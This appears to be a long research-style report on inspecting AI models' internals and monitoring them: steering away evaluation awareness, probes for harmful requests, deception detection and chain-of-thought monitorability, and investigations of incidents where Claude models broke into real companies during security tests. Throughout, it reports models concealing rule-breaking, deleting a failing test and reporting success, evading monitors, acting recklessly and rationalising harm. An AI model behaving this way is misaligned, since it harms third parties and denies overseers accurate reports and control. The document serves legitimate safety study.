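Nobody knows how a released model would have acted if it had believed the situation was real, so nobody can tell whether steering reproduced that behaviour. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin and colleagues created a case with a known answer by training a language model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) when it was being evaluated but not when it was in use.

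Researchers trained a model in two stages to use type hints when it was being evaluated. They first trained it on documents which said that it had this habit and that a certain cue always meant it was being tested. They then repeatedly sampled its answers and trained it on those that used type hints in evaluations. The finished model used type hints more in evaluations than when deployed.

The researchers took their steering direction from the original model, before either stage of training, so the direction could not have picked up the new habit. Steering along it made the trained model write code as it would in use, even when the cue was present. This is good evidence that the method can work, but the case was easy in some ways. Type hints have no moral content, so a direction that mixed test awareness with ethics could work in this experiment and still produce misleading results in a test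 for blackmail. The habit was also planted, and planted habits may be easier to shift than those that develop in normal training.

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reached a similar conclusion about awareness without using steering. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reports causal evidence that models acted covertly less often when their written reasoning treated the situation as a test, and more often when it did not. Agreement between two such different interventions makes it more likely that awareness affects behaviour, but it doesn't validate the particular rates that Anthropic measured.

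### Measuring silent awareness in later models

Anthropic tried to count how often Mythos Preview recognised a test without saying so. The company discarded automated audit scenarios that openly mentioned testing, then used an activation explainer to describe the model's activation just before each answer in the remaining audits. A language model then judged whether the descriptions or the answers showed awareness of being tested.

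In these conversations, 83.0 per cent of the model's turns showed no sign of awareness, 9.4 per cent were ambiguous and 7.6 per cent showed awareness, which was mostly unverbalised. In one case, a customer of an invented credit union asked to add a beneficiary to an account and hinted that they did not expect to live long. The model gently offered crisis resources and wrote about the customer as a real person, but the explainer described the exchange as a safety test.

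Because an explainer can produce false details, Anthropic applied the same method to 465 coding sessions between its staff and the model. Only seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3 per cent, showed signs of awareness, which suggests that the explainer's errors do not fully account for the 7.6 per cent figure. But coding sessions differ greatly from scenarios involving suicidal customers or darknet uranium sales, and Anthropic notes that false signs of awareness might be more common in real high-stakes conversations. The researchers also trained a probe for the same purpose, but its results were noisy and agreed only weakly with the explainer's, so independent confirmation is limited to a few transcripts that both methods flagged.

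Steering an early version of Mythos Preview away from awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with people who wanted to misuse it. Control directions, derived from contrasts such as a train arriving and a train leaving, had smaller or insignificant effects. No steered conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

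Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 again described rates of awareness as significant, and said the awareness was not always verbalised. Mythos 5.2 followed in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse.

The 5.2 card uses a new scoring system. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. These percentages are not comparable with the 7.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, because that figure was based on single turns.

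The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes these figures and objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is a good one, because a judge may see a connection between a reading and a choice, but only an intervention can show whether the model would have chosen differently. The 43 per cent figure would be harmless if awareness made no difference to what the model did, but the audit results would be worth very little if it prevented most of the misbehaviour.

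### Flagging training transcripts

Developers can also use features to search far more transcripts than people could read. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic chose SAE features for deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and similar concepts, and periodically sampled transcripts from training. It flagged a transcript if a feature's peak strength was in the top 1 per cent compared with a reference set. Another Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups where, for example, the model was merely reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

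This kind of threshold flags transcripts by rank, which doesn't show that anything is wrong with them. In a million transcripts resembling the reference set, each feature would flag about 10,000 even if the model had behaved perfectly. The later filtering is therefore very important.

Anthropic gives three examples out of many. A feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched a file system for the criteria by which its work would be graded. Features for snooping and bypassing security were active when the model got round the limits of its tools by opening an application menu to run commands. A feature for guilt and shame was active when the model emptied files that it couldn't delete, because a mistake in the training set-up had left it without a tool for deleting them.

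Reviewers could confirm from the transcripts that the model had done these things, but not that it represented emptying the files as wrong, which was why that episode was worrying. The examples also don't show how many problems a plain text search would have found, or how many the features missed.

This is the only use with a known practical effect. Anthropic sometimes corrected training problems that the search found, although it doesn't link any of these corrections to the decision to release. It never rewarded or penalised the model for its feature activations. Doing so would have given training another proxy to optimise, and the activations might no longer have been a useful warning.

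### Concealment and destructive actions

The same card describes cases in which early versions of Mythos Preview seemed to hide something. In one case, the model was told not to use macros, small programs that automate tasks, but used them anyway. At the top of its code it set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true, which the rest of the program never used, and it didn't write why. The explainer's descriptions included a marker of compliance for potential checkers and a trick to obscure intent.

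In another session, the model broke a test that had been passing, deleted the test file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The explainer described thoughts about a grader at roughly 10 per cent of tokens, though the model's text never mentioned grading. An SAE feature for knowingly breaking rules was active, but the SAE showed no sign that the model was aware of a grader. Anthropic was inclined to believe the explainer and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature. That may well be right, but the SAE did not confirm the explainer's evidence that the model was aware of a grader, and the researchers did not test whether the hidden thoughts affected what the model did.

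A model's written reasoning was sometimes enough to show that it was hiding something. One model that had seen the answer to its task widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion, and wrote that the range should look tight but not implausibly so. Inspecting the internals mainly helped to judge whether the model had meant to find the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search that revealed the answer, which suggests that it found the answer by accident and only then decided to hide this.

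The best-confirmed findings concern destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Anthropic took real coding sessions, cut them off just before the damage, and let the model continue under different kinds of steering. Unexpectedly, steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and do more damage, while steering towards frustration, paranoia or perfectionism had the opposite effect. Sessions without steering supported this result, as directions for positive emotions were stronger before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought.

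Anthropic found it harder to explain where such behaviour came from. It struggled to trace the changes during training to particular features, and sometimes made more progress by searching the training data for key phrases.

Anthropic had not seen the cover-ups in the final version of Mythos Preview, and believed that destructive actions were much rarer and less severe in that version. Anthropic doesn't credit interpretability with these improvements. Its card for Mythos 5 still reports occasional reckless or destructive actions, with internal signs that the model was aware of crossing a line.

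### METR's review of Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses such findings to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It claims that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment. The assessment of a model before release is one of four supports for the second claim, along with experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, and an analysis of how Anthropic trained the current models. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

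Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

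Anthropic gathered evidence about capabilities by testing whether Mythos Preview could misbehave undetected. In one test, it told the model to complete a harmful task alongside a legitimate one without alerting a monitor. Under realistic conditions, the model succeeded only 4 to 5 per cent of the time. In another, it told the model to take a certain action in 1 per cent of cases, to test whether it could misbehave too rarely for testers to notice. The model never took the action in 4,000 tries unless the prompt supplied a source of randomness or a method for producing it.

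These are behavioural tests, and a model could deliberately do badly on them. But if the results are right, a model could do only limited harm even if its aims were bad. This argument gets weaker as models become more capable. Evidence that a model's aims are good would not weaken in this way, but the reviewers found that evidence inadequate.

METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR did not inspect the models' internals itself. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during publication.

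Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to incidents that had come to light, not to anything found by inspecting the models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the later 5.2 card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with the "low" rating.

### What developers choose to publish

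Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing. It discusses evaluation awareness but does not list the inspection of internals as a separate approach. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs that lets outsiders examine its open Gemma 2 models. Its 2025 reports on the more capable Gemini models described output-based tests of stealth and situational awareness. Neither company seems to have published a pre-release white-box assessment nearly as detailed as Anthropic's.

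This doesn't show that Anthropic's models are safer or that the others do no such work internally. Anthropic's openness also has limits. The company selects the case studies and ran many of the experiments on versions of the models that it did not release. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed the redactions because the agreement allowed METR to do so. Without such an agreement, readers might not know that evidence had been withheld.

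Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only a model's final version could not have caught some recent incidents, because they arose much earlier in development.

### When an inspection finds nothing

Anthropic found no features for deception or secrecy among those that grew most during Sonnet 4.5's training, but warned that this did not rule out deception. The comparison would have missed a feature that was equally strong before and after training. The SAE might also have lacked a feature for the relevant kind of deception, as the SAE for Mythos Preview apparently lacked one for awareness of a grader.

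How reassuring a clean result is depends on how often the method catches the fault when it is there. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden aim, and uses a method that never gives false alarms. If the method catches a share d of hidden aims, the probability after a clean result is

0.1 × (1 − d) / (0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9)

The probability falls from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent if d is 90 per cent, but only to about 7 per cent if d is 30 per cent. Experiments with planted faults can give a value for d, but it varies greatly with how researchers plant the fault. Nobody knows d for a released model, because there is no set of released models whose true aims are known. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that there are no settled methods even for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control.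 Two auditors could therefore agree on every reading from a model's internals and still reasonably disagree about whether a clean result made the model much safer to release.

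## Monitoring internals during use

A developer that cannot rule out faults before release can keep checking the model afterwards, for example by having other language models read every conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) tested classifiers that do this and block harmful exchanges. The classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model and made it refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of 5,000 real conversations. A monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the cost.

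Probes on the model's activations take much less compute, and two companies published detailed accounts of them in January 2026. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind detects prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

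### What the probe reads

Google's probe reads the activation for every token of the user's prompt at one layer near the middle of the model. Anthropic's probe can read activations from several layers, joined into one long list of numbers. It also checks the answer as the model writes it, so the system can react before the answer is complete.

A probe adds little computation because it uses activations the model has already computed, whereas a second model would have to process the whole text again. A model with 70 billion weights does roughly 140 billion arithmetic operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. If its activations have 8,192 numbers, a linear probe on one layer adds only about 16,000 operations per token. Google's probes are more elaborate, but they still use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation a Gemini model needs to read the prompt.

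Probes offer this saving but are less flexible than text-reading monitors, which work on any model. A probe needs white-box access, and the developer has to recheck it, and perhaps retrain it, whenever the model's weights change.

### Combining scores over a long conversation

The probe scores every token, but the system has to make one decision about the whole prompt. Suppose scores above zero suggest an attack, and a user submits a 100,000-token prompt. It is all code scoring −2 per token, except for a 50-token request for help with an attack, which scores +4 per token. The average over the whole prompt is −1.997, so a system that used the average would miss the request.

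Taking the highest single score would catch the attack, but one odd token in harmless code could raise a false alarm. A compromise is to average the scores within every run of ten consecutive tokens and take the highest average. The attack still scores +4. A lone token that scores +3 among neighbours at −2 gives an average of only −1.5, too low to raise an alarm.

Kramár and colleagues tested methods like these on prompts of up to about a million tokens, made by combining short requests with large amounts of code:

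| Monitor | Long attack prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average of all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, peak of a running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% |
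| Gemini 2.5 Pro reading the text | 13.4% | 0.2% |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but this was not enough for long prompts, because the surrounding text still diluted a short attack. Another probe, which relied on the highest-scoring single tokens, missed none of the attacks in long prompts but flagged 82 per cent of the harmless prompts.

An attention probe trained on long prompts also solved the problem, but training it was 22 times as expensive. The ten-token method needed only short training prompts, and the researchers used it for most of their further experiments.

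In one study, researchers trained 100 copies of each probe from different random starting points and kept the copy with the lowest error on a separate set of prompts. On the final test, another copy often did much better than the one they kept. Probes are trained models too, so underspecification affects them just as it affects the models they monitor.

Anthropic's training labels applied to whole exchanges, which created a further difficulty. The first sentences of a harmful answer may be harmless, and a probe that learned to flag them would also flag many good answers. Cunningham and colleagues therefore focused training on the tokens most relevant to the label. They also averaged scores over neighbouring tokens, as Google did.

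### What happens when a probe fires

Both designs can send a request flagged by a probe for further checking instead of refusing it outright. Google's cascade uses two thresholds. It lets prompts with low scores through, treats those with high scores as attacks, and sends the rest to a language model. In Anthropic's system, a probe checks every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a classifier that reads the text.

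Anthropic's previous version shows where the money goes. Its first stage was a small language model that cost about a third as much to run as the second stage, and about 10 per cent of traffic went on to the second stage. If running the second stage on everything costs 1, the total was

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The first stage accounted for about 77 per cent of this compute because it processed everything, even though its model needed less compute than the second stage's. Replacing it with a probe that needs almost no compute would cut the total to about 0.1. Cunningham and colleagues report an even larger reduction, by a factor of eight, so they must have saved compute elsewhere as well.

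The new system cost less than one-fortieth as much to run as a single text-reading classifier that checks every exchange. That classifier had cost about 50 per cent more than Anthropic's original pair. If the original pair added about 24 per cent to the cost of running the model, the new system adds roughly 1 per cent. This estimate is rough because Anthropic measured the systems with different models.

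Anthropic ran the new system in shadow deployment, where it processed real traffic without acting on the results, and it flagged 0.05 per cent of that traffic. People also spent more than 1,700 hours trying to bypass it with jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. None found a jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight of the test's dangerous questions. This is good evidence about the system as a whole, but not about the probe alone, because the second stage also read the text.

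### Are probes as accurate as text-reading monitors?

Kramár and colleagues compared their chosen probe with two Gemini models that read the prompt and gave a verdict:

| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Requests that develop over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
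| Requests newly disguised by another model | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary coding | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Single questions about security | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |

The researchers scored each monitor by averaging its errors, giving false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks. Flash had an error of 2.0 per cent, Pro 2.2, the probe 2.6, the smaller Gemini model Flash Lite 3.7 and the simplest linear probe 6.2. According to one of the paper's captions, the probes performed better than language models, but Flash and Pro had slightly lower errors than the probe here. The uncertainty is large enough that the order could easily be wrong.

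The probe did worst on the newly disguised requests, which differed from anything in its training data. Language models are trained on a much wider range of text and usually handle unfamiliar inputs better, though Pro also missed a third of these requests. The probe doesn't always fail on unfamiliar inputs, since it did well on known jailbreaks, which were also new to it. A developer would therefore have to test each kind of input separately.

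Using both kinds of monitor may be better than using only one. When the probe sent 8 per cent of prompts to Flash, the combination had a lower estimated error than either alone, although the margin was again uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues found their probes about as robust as small text-reading classifiers on a fixed collection of jailbreaks. Combining the two improved the results, apparently because they picked up different signs of harm.

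Google has put probes based on this work into versions of Gemini that the public uses. The error rates above come from prepared test sets, some built from real traffic, so they don't show how many attacks the probes catch in actual use.

### Most alerts can be false even when the monitor is good

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 conversation in 100,000 is bad. A monitor detects 99 per cent of the bad conversations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. In 10 million conversations, it gives these results:

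| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Only 99 of about 10,100 alerts, or 1 per cent, are true. Perfect detection would add just one true alert. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would help far more, raising the share of true alerts to about 9 per cent.

The same calculation applies to the published systems. Google's probe flagged 0.7 per cent of harmless prompts about ordinary coding, a rate that would produce about 70,000 false alerts in 10 million prompts. Anthropic's rate of 0.05 per cent would produce 5,000 alerts, and if only 100 conversations were bad, no more than 2 per cent of those alerts could be true.

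This is the main reason for a second stage. If a text-reading model confirmed 95 per cent of the true alerts in the example and dismissed 99 per cent of the false ones, about 94 true alerts and 100 false ones would remain. This assumes the second monitor is as accurate on flagged conversations as on others. But a lecturer's question about a famous data breach might trigger false alerts from both monitors. If the second one dismissed only 80 per cent of the false alerts, 2,000 would remain.

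How many false alerts a developer can accept depends on what an alert triggers. Another automatic check uses few resources, but closing the accounts of thousands of innocent people would seriously harm them.

The developer can count false alarms by reviewing the alerts. To count misses, it would have to find one bad conversation among the nearly 10 million that raised no alarm. It therefore has to estimate how much a monitor detects mostly from test cases, and there are hardly any good test cases for some kinds of misbehaviour.

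### Why deception is harder to label than a dangerous request

Requests for weapons information or help with a cyberattack are fairly easy to label because the evidence is mostly in the text, although some cases are borderline. Cybersecurity specialists labelled many of Google's short prompts, and another specialist could read the same prompts and dispute the labels.

Deception depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve some outcome. They argue that researchers lack the examples needed to test a detector for it, because they cannot confidently label a model's behaviour as strategically deceptive or honest.

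Behaviour can mislead without being strategic. A stick insect's body fools predators, but the insect isn't trying to make them believe anything. A dog may learn to whine at the door as if it needed the toilet because whining gets it into the garden. But a poker player who bluffs is acting on a view of what the opponent will think. A language model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog than the poker player.

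Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment on loan applications that shows how hard the distinction can be to draw. One copy of a model summarised each application and another copy made the decision. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which got the bias past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal the bias, or it may just have learned to write harsher summaries for some people out of habit. Smith and colleagues think the habit more likely because the training was so narrow, but say that only further investigation could settle it. If a deception probe did not flag these summaries, it would be unclear whether the probe had missed deception or there was none to detect.

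An investigator can test whether behaviour is strategic by changing the circumstances. If a dog keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, it probably isn't reasoning about the owner's beliefs. Similarly, researchers can change what a model has been told about its audience and see whether it adapts its statements. Each example takes careful work, and a detector needs many examples.

To produce examples of lying, researchers often put a model in a fictional scenario that encourages it to lie, as the blue team did to train its probes in the sandbagging game, but the model may only be playing a part. A prompt may also change what the model believes, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may be sincere.

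Researchers could settle for detecting statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive, but they would still have to establish what it believes. Training a model to deceive lets them control its behaviour but doesn't reveal its motive. A detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones, since this sort of generalisation has often succeeded in machine learning, but researchers would need examples of strategic deception to test it. Smith and colleagues consider all these approaches worthwhile but probably insufficient on their own. Most of the difficulties apply equally to detectors that use only a model's text.

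More recent tests have made some of the labels more reliable. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI built a copy of some of its own systems and instructed the model to secretly carry out sabotage, such as disabling monitoring, while doing a normal coding task. Software then checked whether the sabotage had happened, so the label for the action is reliable. However, the model was following instructions, so the test has the same weakness as role-play.

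The cover-ups that Anthropic found in early versions of Claude Mythos Preview are closer to what researchers need, because nobody had asked for them. But Anthropic interpreted them partly by reading the model's internals, so using them to test another white-box detector would be partly circular. There still seems to be no large public collection of unprompted strategic deception that researchers have independently confirmed.

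### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

Developers have also had evidence about what a model is trying to do from its written reasoning, or chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions and answers. Smith and colleagues considered labels based on written reasoning sound for the models of 2025, but doubted that such labels would remain a complete solution.

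OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the most detailed evidence of a decline in how well a model's behaviour can be monitored through its chain of thought. In its tests, a monitor reads the chain of thought and answers a question about what the model did, such as whether a hint changed its answer. The score combines how often the monitor detects the behaviour when it is present and how often it correctly finds nothing. The score was lower for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most reasoning lengths.

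Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. In several tests the difference largely disappeared when the researchers compared longer chains of thought of equal length, but in others it remained. For instance, when a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, its reasoning tended to give a justification that seemed independent of that opinion.

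Astra could also do much more without written reasoning than earlier models, and it was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought. OpenAI gave models instructions about that text, such as avoiding certain words. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When told not to think about a history question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. A model can answer that sort of question from memory, so the example doesn't show that Astra can hide long reasoning. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could use unrelated text to conceal reasoning it needed.

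Monitors that saw only Astra's actions and answers, however, did better than they had with Sol, partly because Astra's answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. In the sabotage test, a specially designed monitor that saw both reasoning and actions caught nearly every case. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also emphasises that the worrying findings come largely from tests in which the company told the model to avoid detection.

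The same overview describes Astra as better aligned than Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. This is encouraging, but Astra could also have received fewer flags because its misbehaviour is harder to detect. It is difficult to tell these explanations apart without another source of evidence.

Anthropic has reported a similar concern. The blog monkfrom.earth quotes a warning in the Mythos Preview card that the model can do more reasoning in a single pass through its layers, which makes it more plausible that strategic thinking would never appear in its text. According to the blog, when Mythos Preview continued an attempt to compromise its task, its visible reasoning failed to match its actions 65 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8 per cent for Sonnet 4.6.

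The evidence for Claude Mythos 5.2 is less direct. Internal readings often linked its choices to awareness of being tested, but cheema notes that a model may also express such awareness in writing. The readings therefore don't show that Mythos 5.2 puts less of its thinking into words.

### A greater need for probes, but no proof that they work

If a model reaches a decision without writing out its reasons, whatever led to the decision must still pass through its activations. A monitor that reads text cannot detect those unwritten reasons. When the model does write out its reasoning, that reasoning may persuade the monitor, as happened in a real incident. OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating.

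By Zhong and colleagues' theorem, a less informative explanation leaves more that a white-box tool could add, but it does not guarantee that the tool will add anything. The information could be spread over many layers, or take a form that a simple probe cannot read.

Google's and Anthropic's results don't fill this gap. They show that probes can help detect certain dangerous requests with very little compute, and probes are worth using for that. But a probe that detects conversations about nerve agents doesn't necessarily detect when the model is lying about its work.

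The decline also makes deception probes harder to test. Researchers have used chains of thought to decide which examples to label as deceptive, and these labels become less reliable as models write less. A developer could then have more reason to install a deception probe but less evidence about whether it would flag deception when it occurs.

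## Investigations after real incidents

After an incident, investigators already know that a model did something harmful, so they can concentrate on why. In 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each had to investigate why Claude models had attacked real people's systems during security tests.

### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and described three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported that a later search of about 481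 million transcripts had found no others as severe.

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. The models also ran without the safeguards against misuse that Anthropic adds to its released models.

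- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all of them security companies' scanners. One leaked its login details, which the model used to enter that company's live database.
- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically. It looked for the target on the internet, broke into an unrelated company's system, and stopped after recognising the company as real.
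- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It attacked the company in four separate runs, downloading user data and, in at least one run, deleting an account.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the exercise, but the command for doing so did not work, and it later broke into a third party's machine.

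### Anthropic changes its account

In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the systems it reached were part of the simulation. Anthropic considered this belief arguably reasonable given the prompts, and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its evidence for the belief was mainly the models' chains of thought.

That evidence was already mixed. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year.

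In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now blamed two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm.

The two accounts suggest different remedies. If the models were only misinformed, accurate prompts and a properly sealed test would fix most of the problem. If a model interprets evidence to suit its task, it may go wrong again wherever the evidence is ambiguous.

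### Four ways to investigate Mythos 5

Anthropic used four methods on the Mythos 5 transcript:

| Method | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | The model labelled about 1% of the evidence it met as real; separate copies judged 79% of it real | The text may omit what influenced the model |
| Asking follow-up questions | Admissions of possible real-world harm fell from about 88% to near zero during the run | Answers depend on the wording |
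| Resampling from edited transcripts | Signs of realism changed what the model said but not what it did | Edited transcripts may be unrealistic |
| Interpretability tools | Some activations suggested doubt where the text expressed none | The tools can invent details and are hard to interpret |

The first comparison tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. Researchers showed a separate copy of Mythos 5 each result that the model had received during the incident, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether the result came from a real or simulated system. The original model had described 72 per cent of the results as simulated and had not addressed the question for another 27 per cent.

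The gap between 79 and 1 per cent somewhat exaggerates the bias. The copies had to answer a question, whereas the original model could stay silent. The original model also had good reason to expect a simulation, because the prompt said there was no internet access. Suppose the prompt makes a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each new sign is independent and twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. After one sign, a simulation is still about 50 times as likely, so a model could reasonably dismiss the sign. But after ten signs, the real internet is about ten times as likely.

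The signs of a real environment that Mythos 5 saw were not fully independent, since a very good simulation would produce many of them together. But the model never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real, and it grew more certain that it was in a simulation as the signs accumulated. This behaviour is hard to explain as a sensible use of the prompt.

### What the model said when asked

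To ask follow-up questions, researchers cut the transcript off at many points, inserted a question from a person, and sampled the model's answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, about 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect the real world. That share fell to about 15 per cent well before the model published anything, and was near zero when it did.

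Later it jumped back to about 40 per cent, just after a compaction, in which software replaces a transcript that has become too long with a summary. The compaction changed the text in front of the model but nothing in the outside world, so the model's answers seem to have depended heavily on how that text presented the situation.

The model's answers also depended on who would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of ordinary answers, but in 27 per cent when the question was presented as a private note that its operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm, researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56 per cent of these cases it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7 per cent. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then called that figure a "lazy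 hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent.

Anthropic argues that when two answers contradict each other, at least one cannot be an honest report of the model's beliefs. This assumes that the model had a settled belief. It may instead have worked out a new answer each time, influenced by the question. The contradictions would then show that its answers were unreliable, but not that it was hiding anything. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

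### Changing the evidence and running the model again

Resampling avoids some of this difficulty because it measures actions. Researchers take the transcript up to a chosen point and have the model continue it many times, both with the original text and with something in it changed. If the model behaves differently in the two cases, the change is probably the cause.

Anthropic resumed the run from two early points and added details suggesting either a real or a simulated internet, such as different security certificates. At the second point, just before the model committed to its plan, signs of a real internet raised the share of continuations in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. But the model acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of continuations from that point, whichever details it saw. From the earlier point, it did so in between 74 and 89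 per cent of continuations in every condition.

The researchers then added one line stating that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica. After reading this, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish it. So whether its targets were real did affect its behaviour, but it seems to have treated anything short of near certainty as permission to continue.

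Another experiment reminded the model that only systems named in its task were in scope. The effect faded quickly as the model took more turns:

| Model turns since the reminder | Continuations in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects that the model continues a behaviour partly because its recent text shows it doing so. This could also explain some of the biased reasoning. It also suggests that a model given a rule at the start of a long task may not still follow it hours later.

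Resampling also has weaknesses. When a continuation lasted several turns, another Claude model had to invent the results of each action. The continuations also started from everything Mythos 5 had already done, so some may show how it behaves after going wrong rather than why it went wrong.

### What the model's internals added

Anthropic used two interpretability tools to look for differences between what Mythos 5 wrote and what its activations contained. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations in words. The template lens (T-lens) measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word.

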